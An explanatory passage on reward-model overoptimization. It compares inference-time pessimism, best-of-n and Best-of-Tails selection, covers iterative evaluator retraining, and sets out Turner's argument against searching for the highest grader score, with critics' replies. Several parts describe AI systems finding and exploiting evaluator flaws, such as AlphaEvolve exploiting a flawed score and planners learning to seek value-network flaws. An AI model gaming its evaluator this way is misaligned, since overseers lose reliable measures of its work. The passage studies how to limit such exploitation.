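In best-of-n, the number of draws controls both the chance of finding a good answer and the exposure to errors. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method they call *inference-time pessimism*. It draws N answers and gives each a weight of

w = max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and the program chooses λ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first acceptance. Answers that score below λ have no chance, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line.

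These weights maximize the expected score minus β times the χ² divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the coverage. The expected error is at most √(C · mean squared error), so the penalty directly limits how much optimization can magnify the evaluator's errors.

With a KL penalty, the weights rise exponentially with the score instead. Suppose a bad text has a reference probability of one in a million and a score of 1, while every other text scores 0. The two penalties then lead to these probabilities of selecting the bad text:

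| β | KL penalty | Inference-time pessimism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.0011% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.0021% |

The same β does not mean the same amount of caution under both penalties, but comparing the effects of halving it is still informative. For scores between 0 and 1, pessimism makes a text at most 1 + 1/β times as probable, so halving β at most doubles that limit. Under the KL penalty, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 makes a rare accident nearly certain.

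Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen β and enough draws, pessimism falls short of a comparison policy with coverage C by at most a constant times √(C · ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error. Apart from the constant, this matches their lower bound for all methods that sample and score answers. Even with the best N, best-of-N guarantees only a weaker bound of about the cube root of C · ε². If C is 16 and ε is 0.01, the two bounds are 0.04 and 0.12, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee for pessimism also still holds as N grows, although a result that starts better than the guarantee can decline toward it.

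In their experiments, the language model Phi-3-Mini answered grade-school problems (GSM8K), college-level multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and competition problems (MATH). The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single draw, first for pessimism and then for best-of-8,192:

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST, 1.4B | +0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | +3.4 / +3.3 |
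| Gemma, 2B | +5.6 / +4.1 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +18.4 / +15.4 |
| Llama, 3B | +12.0 / +12.1 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +12.4 / +13.1 | +21.1 / +16.2 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

Pessimism did better than best-of-n in eight of the twelve comparisons and was less than one point behind in the other four. Many of the differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favors pessimism, because it uses the best β for each case but does not tune the number of draws for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because the answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n can be nearly optimal in that case.

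### Tail-aware selection

*Best-of-Tails* switches between exponential and linear weights from prompt to prompt. Its weight for an answer with score r is

(1 + (α − 1) · r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ now sets the strength of selection. As α approaches 1, the weight approaches the exponential e^(r/λ), and at α = 2 it is linear. With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 gets 22,026 times the weight of an answer that scores 0 under the exponential rule, 36 times at α = 1.5, and 11 times at α = 2.

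The method sets α to 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ estimates how plentiful high scores are on that prompt and κ₀ is typically the median estimate over all prompts. It selects cautiously when high scores are plentiful but aggressively when they are rare, on the theory that a mild rule would then seldom pick out the few excellent answers.

In the tests where best-of-n lost accuracy at large budgets, pessimism leveled off early. The adaptive rule reached a higher peak accuracy than pessimism and didn't decline later as best-of-n did. With Mistral 7B and the Gemma reward model on competition mathematics, the adaptive rule beat all the alternatives, but in other pairings it only matched best-of-n or pessimism.

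The rule's weakness is that it estimates κ from scores alone, without checking whether any answers are correct. If high scores are rare on a prompt because the reward model has overrated a single strange text, the rule may select more aggressively. In tests by Gui and colleagues, the spread of the highest scores also did not predict selection failures.

### Good states beyond the limit

These methods limit the probability of good states as well as bad ones. If an excellent plan has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference distribution, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% selects it at most 0.01% of the time. To select it half the time, an optimizer must make it 500,000 times as probable as it is under the reference distribution, and a limit loose enough to allow this would also let the optimizer select an equally rare bad state half the time.

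How much limiting the search hurts the results depends on where the good states are. If a model already solves a homework problem in one attempt out of five, finding a correct solution takes little selection. AlphaEvolve found its record-setting function with 50,000 steps through a long guided search, and a method that stayed close to the language model's first proposals would almost certainly have missed it. For such problems, an accurate evaluator helps more than a limit on the search.

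### Repairing the evaluator where the optimizer goes

Developers can also let the policy change and retrain the reward model along the way. They optimize for a while, collect answers from the new policy, have people or software judge them, retrain the reward model on those judgments, and repeat.

When developers label answers from the trained policy, they can focus on the errors that the optimizer reaches and leave the many others uncorrected. Suppose the untuned model writes a certain bad text once in a million attempts, and training has raised the rate to 10%. A sample of 100 answers from the untuned model has a 0.01% chance of including the text, while 100 answers from the trained policy will almost certainly include it.

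Retraining can still lag behind, because the labels come from the previous policy and the next round of optimization produces a different one. If 10,000 labeled answers contain no example of some error, the developers can be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.03%. But a policy that moves 2 more nats could raise the rate from 0.03% to 32%. To guarantee that the error stays below 1%, the next round would have to stop after about 0.025 nats. In ordinary training, the policy's movement is unlikely to all go toward increasing one error, so longer rounds may be safe in practice, but the developers cannot prove this from the labels alone.

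A correction can also lead the optimizer to the next error. Once the reward model scores the old exploit correctly, the highest score may go to a variant that isn't yet in the labels. After KataGo was retrained on ring positions, for example, new adversaries repeatedly found other rings. If a bad answer also fools the judges, retraining will reinforce the error.

Limiting how far the optimizer moves can be combined with retraining the evaluator. After each retraining, the evaluator's error is known on the latest policy's distribution, which becomes the new reference. A limit on the next move keeps the optimizer near that reference until new labels arrive. Over many small moves, the optimizer can reach a good state that a single limit around the original model would have excluded, but every round requires labeling more answers.

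### Turner's argument against searching for the highest score

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that designers should not build agents that search all possible plans for the highest score. Suppose designers want an AI to make diamonds, so they train one part to propose plans and another to grade them by how many diamonds they should produce. The proposer then has an incentive to find plans that get high grades, whether or not they lead to diamonds. Among all possible plans, the one with the highest grade probably exploits an error in the grader. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader secure against a proposer of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

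Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child wants the mother to judge that the child is working hard, and so has a reason to deceive her. The other wants to work hard, thinks of a few ways to do so, and picks one that seems good. This second child can also misjudge strange plans, but has no reason to look for plans that exploit those mistakes. Such an agent could also foresee that an exhaustive search would turn up a plan that fools it, and so choose a different way of planning. Turner concedes that other people could still deceive such an agent.

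The reach bounds support part of this argument. Suppose an agent's habits of thought produce a plan that fools its own evaluator once in a million attempts. If the agent considers three plans for each decision, which Turner gives as a personal maximum for most planning, it chooses a fooling plan at most 0.0003% of the time. An exhaustive search would choose a fooling plan every time if one has the highest score, so an evaluator that is safe for the first agent can be useless for an exhaustive search.

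### Objections from critics

Critics reply that a capable agent must consider more than three plans. People consider few plans, yet they still fall for scams and invent destructive ideologies. An AI that does the intellectual work of a whole society may have to search about as much as the society does. If one plan in a million fools the evaluator, an agent that considers a million plans for a decision has a 63% chance of coming across at least one that does. Critics also expect agents that search more to outcompete those that search less. Turner answers that exhaustive search wastes effort, since the agent must also defend its own evaluator against the plans it generates. After the exchange about ideologies, however, Turner gave more weight to the possibility that dangerous ideas are common.

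One commenter objected that practical planners' estimates are too uncertain to justify picking the strict maximum, so they use a softer rule that gives higher-scoring plans a higher probability. A critic replied that this changes little if one plan's estimated score is far above the rest. The KL example above uses a soft rule of this kind, and at β = 0.05 it still selects the overrated text 99.8% of the time.

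A further objection is that an agent building on plans that "worked before" needs some way to recognize which plans worked, and that is again an evaluator. AlphaEvolve, for example, built on programs that had done well by a flawed numerical score, and it ended up exploiting the flaw. Building on past successes is much safer if people or events in the world reliably reveal which plans succeeded. Turner's proposal therefore depends on where the agent's feedback comes from as well as on how many plans it considers.

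Critics also argue that training can teach a planner to look for flaws. In one critic's example, the planner finds a flaw in its value network about every 100 training steps, and people take about 50 steps to correct it. During those 50 steps, training rewards whatever habit of thought led the planner to the flaw. The correction changes the value network but does not penalize the habit, so the planner may get better at finding new flaws. A defender of Turner's view replied that training constantly rewards habits that lead to real diamonds, so the flaw-seeking habit should lose influence.

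The bound nq cannot settle this disagreement because it assumes that the chance of proposing a plan that fools the evaluator stays fixed. If training raises that chance from one in a million to one in a thousand, an agent that considers only three plans will choose such a plan up to 0.3% of the time.

The outcome may depend on whether corrections also reach the planner. In KataGo's self-play they do, at least for flaws that self-play exposes, because the policy network learns from a search that uses the corrected value network. For other agents, the critic suggested a similar remedy, penalizing the planner whenever people judge a high-scoring result to be bad. However, the critic expected this to make the planner explore less and generalize worse.
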